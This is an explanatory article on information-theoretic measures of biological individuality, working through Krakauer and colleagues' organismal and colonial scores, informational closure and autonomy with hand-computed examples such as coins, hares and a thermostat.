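# Information-theoretic measures of individuality

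## What problem are these measures meant to solve?

Researchers compute information-theoretic measures of individuality from a record of how a system changes over time, to judge whether some part of it forms an individual, and how strongly. The measures come from theoretical biology, where a cell, a colony or a whole society can be a candidate for an individual, as well as a single animal. They use information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to analyse communication. *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) sets out the best-known version.

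Biologists need a notion of the individual in order to count. *Individuals* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) describes how evolutionary biology came to rely on counting, with questions such as how many offspring an organism had or how big a population is. Fruit flies are easy to count because a fly's enclosing surface, the nearly identical genome its cells share, and its ability to reproduce all pick out the same object. Counting is harder in much of the living world, where these three criteria don't all pick out the same object.

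### Where the usual marks disagree

Replication is the first criterion to fail, and ants are the standard example. Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers in ants*, classified 546 species and found that workers are completely sterile in 42% of them. In 95% of the 522 species with data on behaviour, workers produce no offspring while the colony functions normally, whether or not they are physically able to. If an individual must replicate, most worker ants are not individuals. Perhaps the colony is the individual instead. Krakauer and colleagues say that the colony as a whole does not replicate either, but this is too strong, since colonies raise young queens that fly off and found new ones, as *Supergene regulation of ant social organization* describes. They are still right that the colony persists and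 adapts because a few members breed and the rest work, so a test based only on replication misses what the workers contribute.

Viruses pose the opposite problem. They replicate, adapt and keep a recognisable identity, but almost none of the machinery they use is their own. A virus particle carries a mostly inert genome in a protein shell, and it multiplies only by getting a cell to copy that genome and build new shells. Godfrey-Smith calls such things "scaffolded reproducers". Fels, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Giant DNA viruses encode a hallmark translation initiation complex of eukaryotic life*, showed that mimivirus, a giant virus of amoebae, brings its own three-protein complex for starting protein synthesis, and that deleting any one of the three proteins cuts virus production at least a thousandfold. But the complex still works on the host's ribosomes, the cell's protein factories,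 and *The selfish ribosome* reports that no known virus can make proteins unaided. This dependence makes it hard to say where a virus ends. *To be or not to be alive* identifies the virus mainly with the infected cell, where the viral genes are active, rather than with the particle, so most of the "virus" is host.

It is also hard to say what counts as a human individual. In *Revised Estimates for the Number of Human and Bacteria Cells in the Body*, Sender, Fuchs and Milo (2016) estimated that a 70 kg man has about 30 trillion human cells and 38 trillion bacteria, which together weigh 0.2 kg. Their estimate replaced the often-repeated ratio of ten bacteria to every human cell. Many of these bacteria help with digestion and development, so some biologists treat the host and its microbes as a single unit, the holobiont. But people pick up many of their microbes from their surroundings rather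 than from their parents, so Godfrey-Smith concludes that the combination may be an organism but does not reproduce as a unit.

A shared genome does not settle what counts as an individual either. Hundreds of aspen trunks can grow from one root system with one genome. A strict genetic criterion also implies that a bacterium that divides without mutating has grown rather than reproduced.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals* cites a survey by two historians who found 23 criteria of individuality in two centuries of literature. Different parts of biology may simply need different criteria. Krakauer and colleagues, however, suspect that membranes, germ lines and immune systems are particular solutions to a more general problem, holding together over time, and that a definition based on these solutions will miss anything that solved the problem in another way. They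 want a definition that would work for a visitor to an exoplanet who has measurements but no idea what the local life looks like.

### The proposal

Krakauer and colleagues propose that an individual is an aggregate whose present predicts its own future. They use Shannon's theory, which describes a sender, a noisy channel and a receiver, and treat the aggregate at one moment as the sender and the same aggregate a moment later as the receiver. If nearly all the information that could get through does, they count that as evidence of individuality. Whether prediction is enough, or an individual must also cause its own future, is disputed.

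The idea grew out of work on viruses by Krakauer and Zanotto (2009), who asked in *Viral individuality and limitations of the life concept* in what sense a virus is an individual. Krakauer, Bertschinger and three colleagues ​released a preprint, *The Information Theory of Individuality*, in 2014 and published the journal article in March 2020. The article credits Krakauer and Zanotto with the name "autonomy" for the information a system's present state carries about its next state. The formulas hardly changed between the preprint and the article, but "genomic determination" became "endogenous determination", and two kinds of autonomy became "organismal" and "colonial" individuality. The article also worked out a finer split of the information that the preprint had left to a footnote. Quanta Magazine's *What Is an Individual?*, a report on the 2020 paper, traces the underlying picture to the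 zoologist Georges Cuvier, who in the early 1800s likened life to a vortex that keeps its form while matter streams through it.

The proposal rests on three assumptions. The first is that individuality comes in degrees, so one asks how much of it a virus has rather than whether it has any. As an everyday example, Krakauer and colleagues noted in 2014 that blood cells act more independently than neurons.

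They also assume that individuality can arise at any level of organization, from molecules to cultures, so the definition can't include features peculiar to cells or animals. The resulting definition is broad. Quanta Magazine lists companies, cities, artificial intelligence and theories among David Krakauer's candidates for individuality, and he is happy to include tornadoes as weakly individual. In the same report, Maxwell Ramstead says he thinks a definition that fits a hurricane still lacks whatever sets organisms apart.

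Finally, individuals can be nested, as organelles are in cells, cells in bodies, and bodies in populations. What counts as environment therefore depends on the candidate individual. For a liver cell, the environment includes the rest of the body, which would be part of the system if the candidate were the whole person.

All three are assumptions rather than findings. A quantity measured in bits comes in degrees whether or not individuality does, and a formula that accepts any set of variables gives a number at every level. The assumptions keep the definition from excluding ant colonies or viruses before anyone has measured them.

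### Measuring prediction in bits

In a hypothetical town, every day is either sunny or rainy, and each day has a 90% chance of having the same weather as the day before. In the long run, half the days are sunny.

*Entropy* measures uncertainty. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a two-headed coin has 0. Someone who knows only that half the town's days are sunny is as uncertain about tomorrow's weather as about a fair coin toss, so H(tomorrow) = 1 bit. For someone who also knows today's weather, the odds are 90 to 10, so the conditional entropy, H(tomorrow | today), is 0.469 bits.

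*Mutual information* is the difference between the two, the uncertainty that the look out of the window removed:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Here the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, out of a possible 1. It is high only when the future is both varied and predictable. In a town where the sun always shines, the weather is perfectly predictable, but the mutual information is zero because there is no uncertainty to remove, which is a little odd for a measure of persistence.

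*Conditional mutual information* is what X tells about Y to someone who already knows Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z).

Yesterday's weather alone carries 0.320 bits of information about tomorrow's, because weather tends to last, but it adds nothing if you already know today's weather. Conditioning on another variable can also increase the information. Suppose a lamp lights only when two fair coins match. One coin alone carries no information about the lamp, but it carries a full bit if you already know the other coin.

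The zero for yesterday's weather means that the weather in this example is a *Markov process*, one in which the present state contains all the information the past has about the future. Whether a process is Markov depends on what the "state" includes. If tomorrow's weather also depended on a slow ocean current that nobody recorded, yesterday's weather would usually help predict tomorrow's again, because it would carry information about the current.

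The *chain rule* says how information from two sources adds up:

I(X,Z;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(Z;Y|X).

Today and yesterday together carry 0.531 bits about tomorrow, and there are two ways to divide the credit:

- today first: 0.531 from today, then 0 from yesterday;
- yesterday first: 0.320 from yesterday, then 0.211 from today.

The total is the same in either order, but today's share falls by more than half when yesterday is counted first. The mathematics doesn't determine which order is right.

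That freedom matters when the two sources are a system and its environment. Krakauer and colleagues divide the measured variables into the system S, which is the candidate individual, and the environment E, which contains the remaining variables. One rule gives the probability of each next state of S based on the present states of both S and E, a second rule does the same for E, and a starting distribution gives the probability of each initial pair of states. S and E together form a Markov process by construction, though S alone may not be one. The researchers then apply the chain rule to the information S and E together provide about the next state of S, once with the system first and once with the environment first, and take their individuality scores from the resulting terms.

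### Choosing the states

Someone has to choose the states before applying these measures. *Coarse-graining* means replacing detailed states with fewer summary states, as a physicist does when describing a gas by its temperature instead of the speeds of its particles. "Sunny" and "rainy" are already coarse-grained, since each covers many different weather conditions.

Suppose another observer in the same town records each day as clear, hazy, drizzle or downpour. Dry and wet spells last as long as before, but a fair coin toss each day decides whether a dry day is clear or hazy, or whether a wet day has drizzle or a downpour. The entropy of a day is now 2 bits, but the mutual information between today and tomorrow is still only 0.531 bits. Merging the four states back into dry and wet halves the entropy to 1 bit and leaves the mutual information unchanged. Grouping clear with drizzle and hazy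 with downpour instead reduces the mutual information to zero, because those groups record only the coin toss, which is independent from one day to the next. Whether we detect an individual could therefore depend on how we group the states. Krakauer and colleagues hope that slowly changing summary variables, like dry and wet here, will often predict a living system better than its rapidly fluctuating details do.

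### Averages over an ensemble

Every quantity above is an average. On nine days in ten, today's weather correctly predicts tomorrow's and makes it 0.85 bits less surprising. On the tenth, the prediction is wrong, and tomorrow's weather is 2.32 bits more surprising than it would have been with no information. The 0.531 bits is the average over both kinds of day, and no single day has that value.

Mutual information is an average over an *ensemble*, the collection of runs, times or copies from which the probabilities come. The ensemble is easy to overlook because the symbol I(X;Y) does not show it, but changing it can change the mutual information even when the mechanism stays the same. For example, if the 90% rule still holds but the ensemble contains nineteen sunny present days for every rainy one, the mutual information between the present day and the next falls from 0.531 bits to about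 0.115.

In a town where the sun always shines, today's weather gives zero bits of information about tomorrow's, however long the record. Across a thousand towns, half of them always sunny and half always rainy, a town's weather today gives one bit about its weather tomorrow. Whether the first town carries information about its own future therefore depends on whether the average runs over its days or over the towns. In the formalism of Krakauer and colleagues, this dependence enters through the starting distribution, which can be any probability distribution over the initial states. A biologist studying ant colonies might follow one nest for ten years or a thousand nests for two days each, and the two studies could produce different numbers of bits even if the colonies work in exactly the same way.

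## How does the information theory of individuality score a candidate?

Krakauer and colleagues give every candidate three scores, all of them in bits.

S and E are the present states of the system and its environment, and S′ and E′ are their states one step later. The scores describe only the rule, or noisy channel, that produces S′ from S and E. But the channel that produces E′ also affects the scores, because over many steps it helps determine how closely S and E are correlated.

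The total predictive information is

I(S,E; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|S,E).

None of the three scores can exceed this total, and the total can't exceed H(S′), so a candidate with only two possible states never scores above 1 bit.

### Two ways to divide the credit

The chain rule divides this total in two ways, depending on which source comes first:

- system first: I(S,E; S′) = I(S′;S) + I(S′;E|S);
- environment first: I(S,E; S′) = I(S′;E) + I(S′;S|E).

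Krakauer and colleagues take their scores from three of these four terms.

- *Organismal individuality*, A* = I(S′;S), is what the system's present state tells about its next state when nobody looks at the environment.
- *Colonial individuality*, A = I(S′;S|E), is what the system's present state adds for someone who already knows the environment.
- *Environmental determination*, nC = I(S′;E|S), is what the environment adds for someone who already knows the system. The letters stand for "non-closure", because a system with nC = 0 is informationally closed.

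The remaining term, I(S′;E), is the information the environment alone carries about S′. Bourrat (2024) calls it environmental influence in *Adding causality to the information-theoretic perspective on individuality*. Both splits add up to the same total, so A* + nC = A + I(S′;E).

The two splits differ in how they assign information available from both sources. For example, some imaginary hares have white coats whenever there is snow and brown coats whenever there is none. Half the months are snowy, and a hare has a 90% chance of having the same coat next month as this month. This month's coat carries 0.531 bits about next month's, as today's weather did about tomorrow's in the two-weather town. The snow always matches the coat, so it carries the same 0.531 bits. For the same hares, putting the system first assigns all of this information to the coat, giving A* = 0.531 and nC = 0, while putting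 the environment first assigns it all to the snow, giving A = 0.

The choice between A and A* began as a judgement about whether the system or its environment controls the other. In a 2006 working paper, later published as *Autonomy* (2008), Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues wanted to measure how autonomous a system is. They proposed conditioning on the history of the environment, which gives a quantity like A. They thought this works well when the system can't influence its environment at all, because any correlation between the two must then come from the environment. When the system fully controls its environment, conditioning would subtract the system's own contribution from its score, so they recommended ignoring the environment, which gives A*. Neither recommendation clearly applies when influence runs both ways, as it does for most living things.

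### Three coins worked by hand

One-bit systems are small enough to score by hand. In each of these, S is the upper face of a coin on a table, and E is the upper face of a second coin that someone tosses every minute.

**The constant coin.** Suppose S is a coin with heads on both sides. Its next face is certain, so A*, A and nC are all 0.

**The coin nobody touches.** S is an ordinary coin that someone tossed once and then left alone. Across many such tables, half the coins show heads, so H(S′) = 1. The present face determines the next one, so H(S′|S) = 0 and A* = 1. Knowing E doesn't help predict the face of S, so H(S′|E) is still 1. Learning S then removes all of that uncertainty, so A = 1. Once S is known, E adds no information, so nC = 0. Physically, this coin behaves exactly like the two-headed one. It gets the top score instead of zero because, as with the thousand towns, the entropy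 is calculated across many copies that differ from one another.

**The coin a stranger turns over.** Every minute, the stranger tosses E and turns S over if E lands heads. Logicians call this rule XOR, or "exclusive or". Someone who sees only S learns nothing about its next face, since the stranger is as likely to turn it over as not:

- H(S′) = 1 and H(S′|S) = 1, so A* = 0.
- H(S′|S,E) = 0, because the present face and the toss together settle the next face.
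- nC = H(S′|S) − H(S′|S,E) = 1.
- H(S′|E) = 1, because the toss says whether S will turn over but not which face it shows now. So A = 1 − 0 = 1.

The total is 1 bit. Counting the system first credits the whole bit to the environment (0 + 1), and counting the environment first credits it to the system (also 0 + 1). The source counted second is credited with everything because neither coin is informative until you know the other. In the hare example, all the information was credited to the source counted first.

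### Shared, unique and synergistic information

Hares and turned coins are two different reasons for the splits to disagree, and conditional mutual information doesn't tell them apart when both are present. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced a finer split for this purpose, now known as partial information decomposition. It divides what two sources carry about a target into four non-negative parts:

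- information unique to the first source;
- information unique to the second source;
- shared (or redundant) information, which either source would supply;
- synergistic (or complementary) information, which only the two together supply.

For a system and its environment, write these as U_S, U_E, Sh and Syn. Krakauer and colleagues then express the scores as sums:

- A* = Sh + U_S
- A = Syn + U_S
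- nC = Syn + U_E
- I(S′;E) = Sh + U_E

Information unique to the system counts towards both organismal and colonial individuality. Shared information counts only towards organismal individuality, while synergistic information counts towards both colonial individuality and environmental determination. The difference between organismal and colonial individuality, A* − A, is therefore shared minus synergistic information. Krakauer and colleagues call this difference non-trivial informational closure.

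It helps to see what happens when one part makes up the whole total.

| All the information is | Example | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unique to the system | the coin nobody touches | full | full | 0 |
| shared | the hare's coat and the snow | full | 0 | 0 |
| synergistic | the coin a stranger turns over | 0 | full | full |
| unique to the environment | a coin someone sets each minute to match E | 0 | 0 | full |

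Real systems will usually mix the four, and working out the mixture takes an extra assumption. Shannon's quantities give only three independent equations for the four unknown parts, because the chain rule relates the four sums. The extra assumption is a definition of one part, which makes it possible to solve for the other three.

Williams and Beer chose to define the shared part. For each possible outcome of the target, they work out how much each source reduces the surprise of that outcome, take the smaller of the two reductions, and average over the outcomes. This definition can count information as shared when the sources provide equal amounts of different information. Suppose the target is a pair of independent fair coins, and each source shows a different one. Each source makes every outcome 1 bit less surprising, so the definition gives 1 bit of shared information, although neither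 source carries any information about the coin the other shows.

Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, gave the sensible answer in that case, which is no shared information and 1 bit unique to each source. Three of the five authors, Bertschinger, Olbrich and Ay, also worked on the theory of individuality. They began from betting. If S has unique information about S′, there should be some bet on S′ for which a gambler who sees S does better on average than one who sees E. Whether such a bet exists depends only on how S′ goes with S and how S′ goes with E, so they required the unique part to depend only on those two pairings. They then consider every joint distribution of S′, S and E that leaves both pairings as they are, and define

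U_S = the smallest value of I(S′;S|E) among those distributions.

In the example of the coin the stranger turns over, S′ and S, taken as a pair, behave like two independent fair coins, and so do S′ and E. Three independent fair coins have the same two pairwise distributions, and for them I(S′;S|E) = 0. So U_S = 0, and the full bit of A is synergy.

Other researchers have proposed different definitions, and Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice remains disputed. The choice affects only how a score is divided into parts, not the score itself, because A*, A and nC are ordinary Shannon quantities that can be computed without the decomposition. In some cases, even the parts don't depend on the definition. As Bertschinger and colleagues point out, if nC = 0 then the synergy and the environment's unique part must both be zero under any decomposition of this form, since neither can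 be negative and they add up to nC. It follows that U_S = A and Sh = A* − A. The same kind of argument determines the parts in every row of the table above.

Krakauer and colleagues write that the decomposition resolves the ambiguity between the two splits, which seems slightly overstated. The decomposition shows where the ambiguity comes from, but it can't determine whether the shared part belongs to the hare or the snow.

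### The two-unit model

Krakauer and colleagues illustrate the scores with a model that has one binary unit for the system and another for the environment. Each unit is either +1 or −1. With the bias term left at zero, the system's next state s′ has probability

P(s′|s,e) = 1 / (1 + exp[−2s′(αs + βe + γse)]).

The three parameters are couplings. A large α makes the system repeat its own state, and a large β makes it copy the environment. The third, γ, acts through the product of the system's and environment's states, which is +1 when they match and −1 when they don't. If all three couplings are zero, the system's two possible next states are equally likely. The environment follows a formula of the same form with its own couplings.

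In the first case, the environment e is random (a new coin toss at each step), α = 1 and the other couplings are 0. The system is then a noisier version of the coin nobody touches, and keeps its state with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.881. Given the current state, the next state has an entropy of 0.527 bits. Its total entropy is 1 bit, so A* = 1 − 0.527 = 0.473. The environment has no effect on the system, so A is also 0.473 and nC = 0.

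When α = 0 and γ = 5, the next state equals the product of s and e with probability 0.99995, so the system behaves almost exactly like the lamp that lights when two coins match. A* is 0, while A and nC are both 0.999.

Krakauer and colleagues tried many combinations of couplings, first with the random environment and then with one that has a coupling of 2 to its own past, which makes it keep its state about 98% of the time. The formula gives these long-run values for a few settings, where any coupling not listed is zero.

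| System couplings | Environment | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | random | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| β = 5 | random | 0 | 0 | 0.999 |
| γ = 5 | random | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| α = β = 5 | random | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| α = γ = 5 | random | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| β = 5 | with memory | 0.87 | 0 | 0.13 |

With γ = 0, Krakauer and colleagues report that both kinds of individual show up most readily at high α and β, and that the two kinds are indistinguishable there because both consist of information unique to the system. This is right when α is well above β, but not when the two are equal. At α = β = 5 in a random environment, the system's next state is nearly certain if s and e agree and 50/50 if they disagree. Seeing s alone lets you guess correctly three times in four, which gives an A* of 0.19 bits. Seeing both also tells you which guesses to trust, which gives an A of 0.31 bits.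 Because s and e are related to the next state in exactly the same way, neither has any unique information on Bertschinger and colleagues' definition. The 0.31 bits in A are therefore all synergy, which the separate influences of s and e on the next state are enough to produce even though γ is zero.

As γ rises, the organismal and colonial scores diverge. Krakauer and colleagues found colonial individuality strongest where α and β are low, so that nearly all the predictability comes from the interaction. Organismal individuality declines at high γ and persists only where α is also high. At γ = α = 5 it is 0.19 bits, compared with 0.50 for colonial individuality. Krakauer and colleagues also found that A and nC become almost indistinguishable at high γ. This happens because both scores include the synergy and differ only in whose unique information they add to it.

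A high γ also reduces the system's entropy when the other couplings are high. At α = β = γ = 5, the next state is almost always −1 unless both s and e are +1. A random environment soon produces a −1, and the system then drops to −1 and stays there for thousands of steps at a time. In the long run it has almost no entropy, like the two-headed coin. Strong coupling raises the scores only if the system keeps visiting more than one state, so all three scores are close to zero here, although the couplings are as strong as any in the table.

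The environment with memory produces the most surprising result. At high β and low γ, Krakauer and colleagues found high A* together with low A and nC. They interpret this as adaptation, in which the system has internalized information that used to come from outside. But the system is the same in both rows of the table with β = 5. It has no coupling to its own past (α = 0) and only copies the environment. Its organismal individuality is zero when the environment is random and 0.87 out of a possible 1 when the environment changes slowly.

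A thermometer in a slowly warming room works the same way. Its present reading is a good guide to its next reading because the room's temperature persists, and A* counts that persistence as the thermometer's own. A gives a more sensible result here, 0, because someone who knows the room's temperature learns nothing more about the next reading from the present one.

### Three kinds of individual, or three measures of one?

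Krakauer and colleagues describe three forms of individuality, one for each score. In their account, organisms share much information with their environment through adaptation or learning and also hold much private information, so A* should identify them. Microbes share little information with their surroundings and regulate themselves through continual interaction with them, which A should detect. The third form, which nC is supposed to detect, is driven from outside, like the vortices that temperature gradients produce in a fluid. David Krakauer gave Quanta Magazine mammals and birds as examples of the organismal form, an ant colony or a spiderweb for the colonial form, and a tornado for the driven form. *Which Structures Carry Information?* (2024) likewise distinguishes the three forms by how much the system and the environment each contribute.

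These examples are only illustrations. The 2020 article gives scores only for the two-unit model, not for a bird or a spiderweb.

The scores also don't sort candidates into three groups. The coin nobody touches gets the maximum score for both organismal and colonial individuality. The coin a stranger turns over gets the maximum for both colonial individuality and environmental determination, from the same bit of synergy. Krakauer and colleagues allow for hybrids, but these coins are the cleanest examples available, not borderline cases. It is hard to see what is colonial, or regulatory, about a coin that somebody keeps flipping over.

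The problem is worst for nC. Krakauer and colleagues write that when nC is at its minimum, the individual is completely insensitive to its environment, and hence neither organismal nor colonial, and not really adaptive. Their formulas contradict the claim that it is neither organismal nor colonial. Setting nC to zero removes the synergy and the environment's unique information, but it doesn't limit the shared information or the system's unique information. The untouched coin has nC = 0 and scores 1 on both of the other measures. The claim of insensitivity is also too strong, since they explain elsewhere in the article that closure doesn't require causal independence, only that the system's present state already predicts whatever the environment does to it.

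On a charitable reading, Krakauer and colleagues had adaptation in mind. A system can't adapt to surroundings that never affect it, and a coin on a table is a poor candidate for an organism. A theory of living individuals could reasonably require that a candidate be affected by its surroundings, but none of the three scores includes this requirement, and A* is highest for a system that needs no information from outside.

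Bourrat thinks nC should not count as a measure of individuality. Krakauer and colleagues define an individual as something that carries information about itself forward in time, so a measure of individuality should relate a system to its own later states. But nC relates the environment to the system. A low nC doesn't show individuality either, because a system can be free of environmental influence even when its current state is useless for predicting its later ones. For example, a coin that tosses itself every minute, regardless of its surroundings, has nC = 0, just like the untouched coin, but its A* and A are both 0, while the untouched coin's are both 1. Bourrat would instead use nC to measure how sensitive a system is to its environment. If two systems had the same degree of individuality, a difference in nC might indicate a difference in their capacity to change when conditions change.

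This objection is convincing for anyone who accepts the definition, and Krakauer and colleagues had come close to making it themselves. In their 2014 preprint, they took a high nC as a sign that they had chosen the wrong unit of analysis, a collection of poorly integrated parts rather than an individual. By 2020 they were treating the same quantity, with the same formula, as a third form of individuality. Yet in the 2020 article they still suggest, in line with their older view, that if individuality rises and nC falls as you add variables to the system, you are probably capturing more of the individual.

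The colonial label also moved, from A* − A in the 2014 preprint to A in the 2020 article. In 2014 Krakauer and colleagues thought A* − A was best suited to communities of organisms, and expected it to be high when individual and environment were in a complex synergistic relationship. But synergy lowers that difference. For XOR, which the preprint gives as its example of synergy, A* − A is −1. The 2020 change fixes the problem because A rises with synergy.

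Bourrat asks whether Krakauer and colleagues are pluralists about measures, with one concept of individuality and several imperfect ways to quantify it, or pluralists about concepts, with several kinds of individuality and a measure for each. He concludes that they are concept pluralists, since they tie each measure to a type of individuality and give no reason to prefer one measure over the others. However, they also describe the measures as different informational "windows" on individuality, and David Krakauer talks about lenses, which suggests one kind of individuality seen in several ways.

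Bourrat does not object to having several concepts of individuality. But if all three measures are meant to express the same idea, that an individual propagates information through time, it is fair to ask which does so best. In the two-channel setting, he prefers A to the other two. The history supports treating at least A and A* as measures of one thing, because Ay and colleagues introduced them as alternative measures of autonomy under different assumptions about control. On that view, organismal and colonial individuals are not two kinds of individual, and a large gap between the two scores mainly shows that system and environment share information or interact.

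The measure A handles the thermometer well, but it gives the hare's coat a score of 0 whenever coat and snow match perfectly, even if the coat maintains itself and the snow has no effect on it.

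## When is a system autonomous or informationally closed?

Bertschinger, Olbrich and Ay, three of the researchers behind the theory of individuality, had already worked out its main quantities with Jürgen Jost. Their *Information and closure in systems theory* (2006) is about systems that take in no new information from their environment, and their *Autonomy* is about systems that govern themselves. In both papers they faced the problem illustrated by the hare's coat, which is that a system and its environment can carry the same information about what the system will do next.

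### Trivial and non-trivial closure

Loosely speaking, a system is closed if it can be described without reference to its environment (*Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure*, 2014). Bertschinger's group defined a measure of the information flow from the environment into the system, which Krakauer and colleagues later labelled nC, and called a system informationally closed when this flow is zero.

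A system that is unrelated to its environment, like the coin nobody touches, is closed in a way that Bertschinger's group called trivial. Closure is non-trivial when the system is closed despite being closely related to its environment. For example, the snow carries 0.531 bits about next month's coat, but this month's coat already provides the same information.

Bertschinger's group were thinking of cognition. An animal with a good model of its surroundings should be able to predict much of what it will sense, so less new information flows in. According to *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter* (Biehl and Kanai, 2020), the group thought a measure of non-trivial closure might capture modelling in general, without anyone having to identify which part of the system is the model.

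Trivial closure requires the environment to carry no information about the system's next state, either on its own or given the system's present state. Chang, Biehl and colleagues (2020), in *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*, describe trivial closure as complete independence of system and environment, but then write it as I(S′;E) = 0 and infer that nC = 0. This inference fails for the coin a stranger turns over. The toss alone carries no information about the next face, so I(S′;E) = 0, but nC is a full bit.

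### What NTIC measures

Bertschinger's group introduced non-trivial informational closure, or NTIC, to tell the two kinds of closure apart. It is the difference A* − A. Since A* + nC = A + I(S′;E), it also has a second form:

NTIC = A* − A = I(S′;E) − nC.

So NTIC is the information the environment carries about the system's next state, minus the information it adds when the system's current state is already known. If a system is closed, nC = 0 and NTIC equals I(S′;E), which is zero for trivial closure and positive for non-trivial closure. NTIC therefore distinguishes the two kinds of closure, as intended. It is harder to interpret when the system is open, as some examples from the previous section show.

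| System | I(S′;E) | nC | NTIC | Closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the coin nobody touches | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes, trivially |
| the hare's coat | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 | yes, non-trivially |
| a coin someone sets to match a random E | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| the coin a stranger turns over | 0 | 1 | −1 | no |
| a unit that copies a slowly changing environment | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.87 | no |

An NTIC of zero doesn't imply closure. The untouched coin and the coin that someone sets to match E both have an NTIC of zero, though the first is completely closed and the second completely open. *Community First Theory*, a study of how neighbouring sibling cells affect a cell, derives the same formula but calls the case NTIC = 0 "information closure". In that case nC equals I(S′;E), which can be large, so the siblings may still give the cell plenty of new information.

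A high NTIC doesn't imply closure either. The copying unit has an NTIC of 0.87 bits but still takes in 0.13 bits of new information at every step.

Biehl and Kanai found a more extreme case, a system that keeps a tally of random outcomes, such as the heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. They chose it as a sanity check because a statistician can read the tally as a set of beliefs about the coin's bias that improves with every toss, and a good measure of modelling should detect that. They calculated NTIC in its original form, which uses the environment's entire past instead of only its present state. The result is the entropy of the tally minus the entropy of a single toss. For a fair coin, this is 0.5 bits after two tosses and about 3.4 bits after a hundred, and it grows without limit. But the tally can't be used to predict the next toss, so each toss still brings in 1 new bit, and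 the system never becomes closed.

If you use only the latest toss instead of the whole past, the result changes sign. Biehl and Kanai's formula for this one-step version gives −0.5 bits after two tosses and approaches −1 as the tosses continue. The new tally depends on the old tally and the latest toss together, and as the tally grows, the latest toss alone provides less and less information about it. The same system therefore scores very high or close to −1 depending on how much of the environment's past you include.

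It's also doubtful that the growing score measures modelling. Biehl and Kanai keep the coin's bias the same in every run, so the tally can't carry information about it. The 3.4 bits are information about which tosses occurred. Biehl and Kanai point out that the system is just a counter, and that it behaves the same whether or not anyone interprets it as a set of beliefs. They also tried and failed to use the one-step version to track how much a single toss changes those beliefs. Ten more tosses would add much less information about the bias to a tally that begins with thousands of earlier tosses than to a new one, but the formula gives both the same score.

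### Three ways to wire two lamps

Even a system that is closed and has a high NTIC may not be modelling anything. Suppose two lamps, S and E, take turns. When S is on, E is off, and every minute they swap. An electrician could get this pattern in several ways:

- each lamp has its own timer, and the electrician started them in opposite states;
- only E has a timer, and S shows whatever E showed a minute ago;
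- only S has a timer, and E shows whatever S showed a minute ago.

Across many such pairs, half of which start with S on, all three arrangements give A* = 1, A = 0, nC = 0 and NTIC = 1. The lamps behave identically in all three arrangements, so no measure that depends only on their behaviour can distinguish them.

Chang and colleagues, who want to use NTIC to measure levels of consciousness, call the arrangement with two timers *modelling*, because the system has internalised the environment's pattern and runs on its own. When S copies E, they call it *passive adaptation*. Copying produces closure here only because E is perfectly predictable. They expect closure through copying to be rare in practice, since most systems sense their environment incompletely and with noise, and a copy of an unpredictable signal is itself unpredictable. They argue that a system can reach a higher NTIC by modelling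 its environment than by copying the signals it gets from it, if the environment is more predictable than those signals. In a noisy world, a high NTIC is therefore some evidence of modelling, but not proof.

### Two requirements for autonomy

Ay and colleagues based their measure of autonomy on two requirements. The environment must not determine what the system does, which they called non-heteronomy, and the system must determine its own next state. Both requirements enter the formula for autonomy over the last m states of the environment:

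A_m = H(S′ | last m states of E) − H(S′ | S, last m states of E).

The first term is the uncertainty about the system's next state given the environment's recent past. It is zero when that past fully determines the next state. The second term is the uncertainty that remains when the system's present state is also known, and it is high for a system that changes at random. For an autonomous system, the first term should be high and the second low.

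When m = 1, A_m is the colonial individuality A. Ay and colleagues allowed for longer histories because a system can react to something that happened several steps ago. If you condition only on the environment's present state, a delayed reaction looks like the system's own doing.

They tried the measure on simple automata, an agent moving in space, gliders (small patterns that travel across the grid in the Game of Life), and Varela and colleagues' model of a self-producing system. A household thermostat is a simpler example that shows how the two requirements work.

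### A thermostat

Suppose a thermostat reads the room as cold, mild or hot. It turns the heater on when the room is cold, turns it off when the room is hot, and leaves the switch alone when the room is mild. S is the switch's position and E is the reading. At first, the heater is too weak to affect the room, and each reading is random, with a 25% chance of cold, 50% of mild and 25% of hot.

The thermostat meets the self-determination requirement, since the switch's current position and the reading together determine its next position. Whether the environment determines the thermostat depends on how far back you look. If you know only the latest reading, you can't predict the switch's position when that reading is mild, which is half the time, so A_1 is 0.5 bits. If you know the last two readings, you can't predict it only when both were mild, so A_2 is 0.25 bits. Each further reading halves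 the score, because the switch's position is always set by the last reading that wasn't mild, and a longer record is more likely to include that reading.

Now suppose a fault makes the thermostat's switch flip by itself one time in ten during mild readings. With a short history, the fault lowers the score because it makes the switch less predictable. It raises the score when the history is long, because the timing of the flips can't be inferred from the readings but still affects the switch's present position.

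Finally, suppose the thermostat works properly and the heater is powerful. Each minute, the reading rises one step if the heater is on, up to hot, and falls one step if it's off, down to cold. The room runs through a six-minute cycle. You can't tell the switch's position from a mild reading alone, so A_1 = 0.33 bits. But if the reading before it was cold, the room must be warming up, which means the heater is on. So two readings are enough to bring the score to zero.

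| Autonomy in bits, given | 1 reading | 2 readings | 3 readings | all past readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weak heater | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0 |
| weak heater, faulty switch | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| powerful heater | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These results are strange. With a complete record of readings, only the broken thermostat has any autonomy. The score of the thermostat that actually controls its room falls fastest, because the room's history largely records what the heater did, and conditioning on that history attributes the heater's effects to the room.

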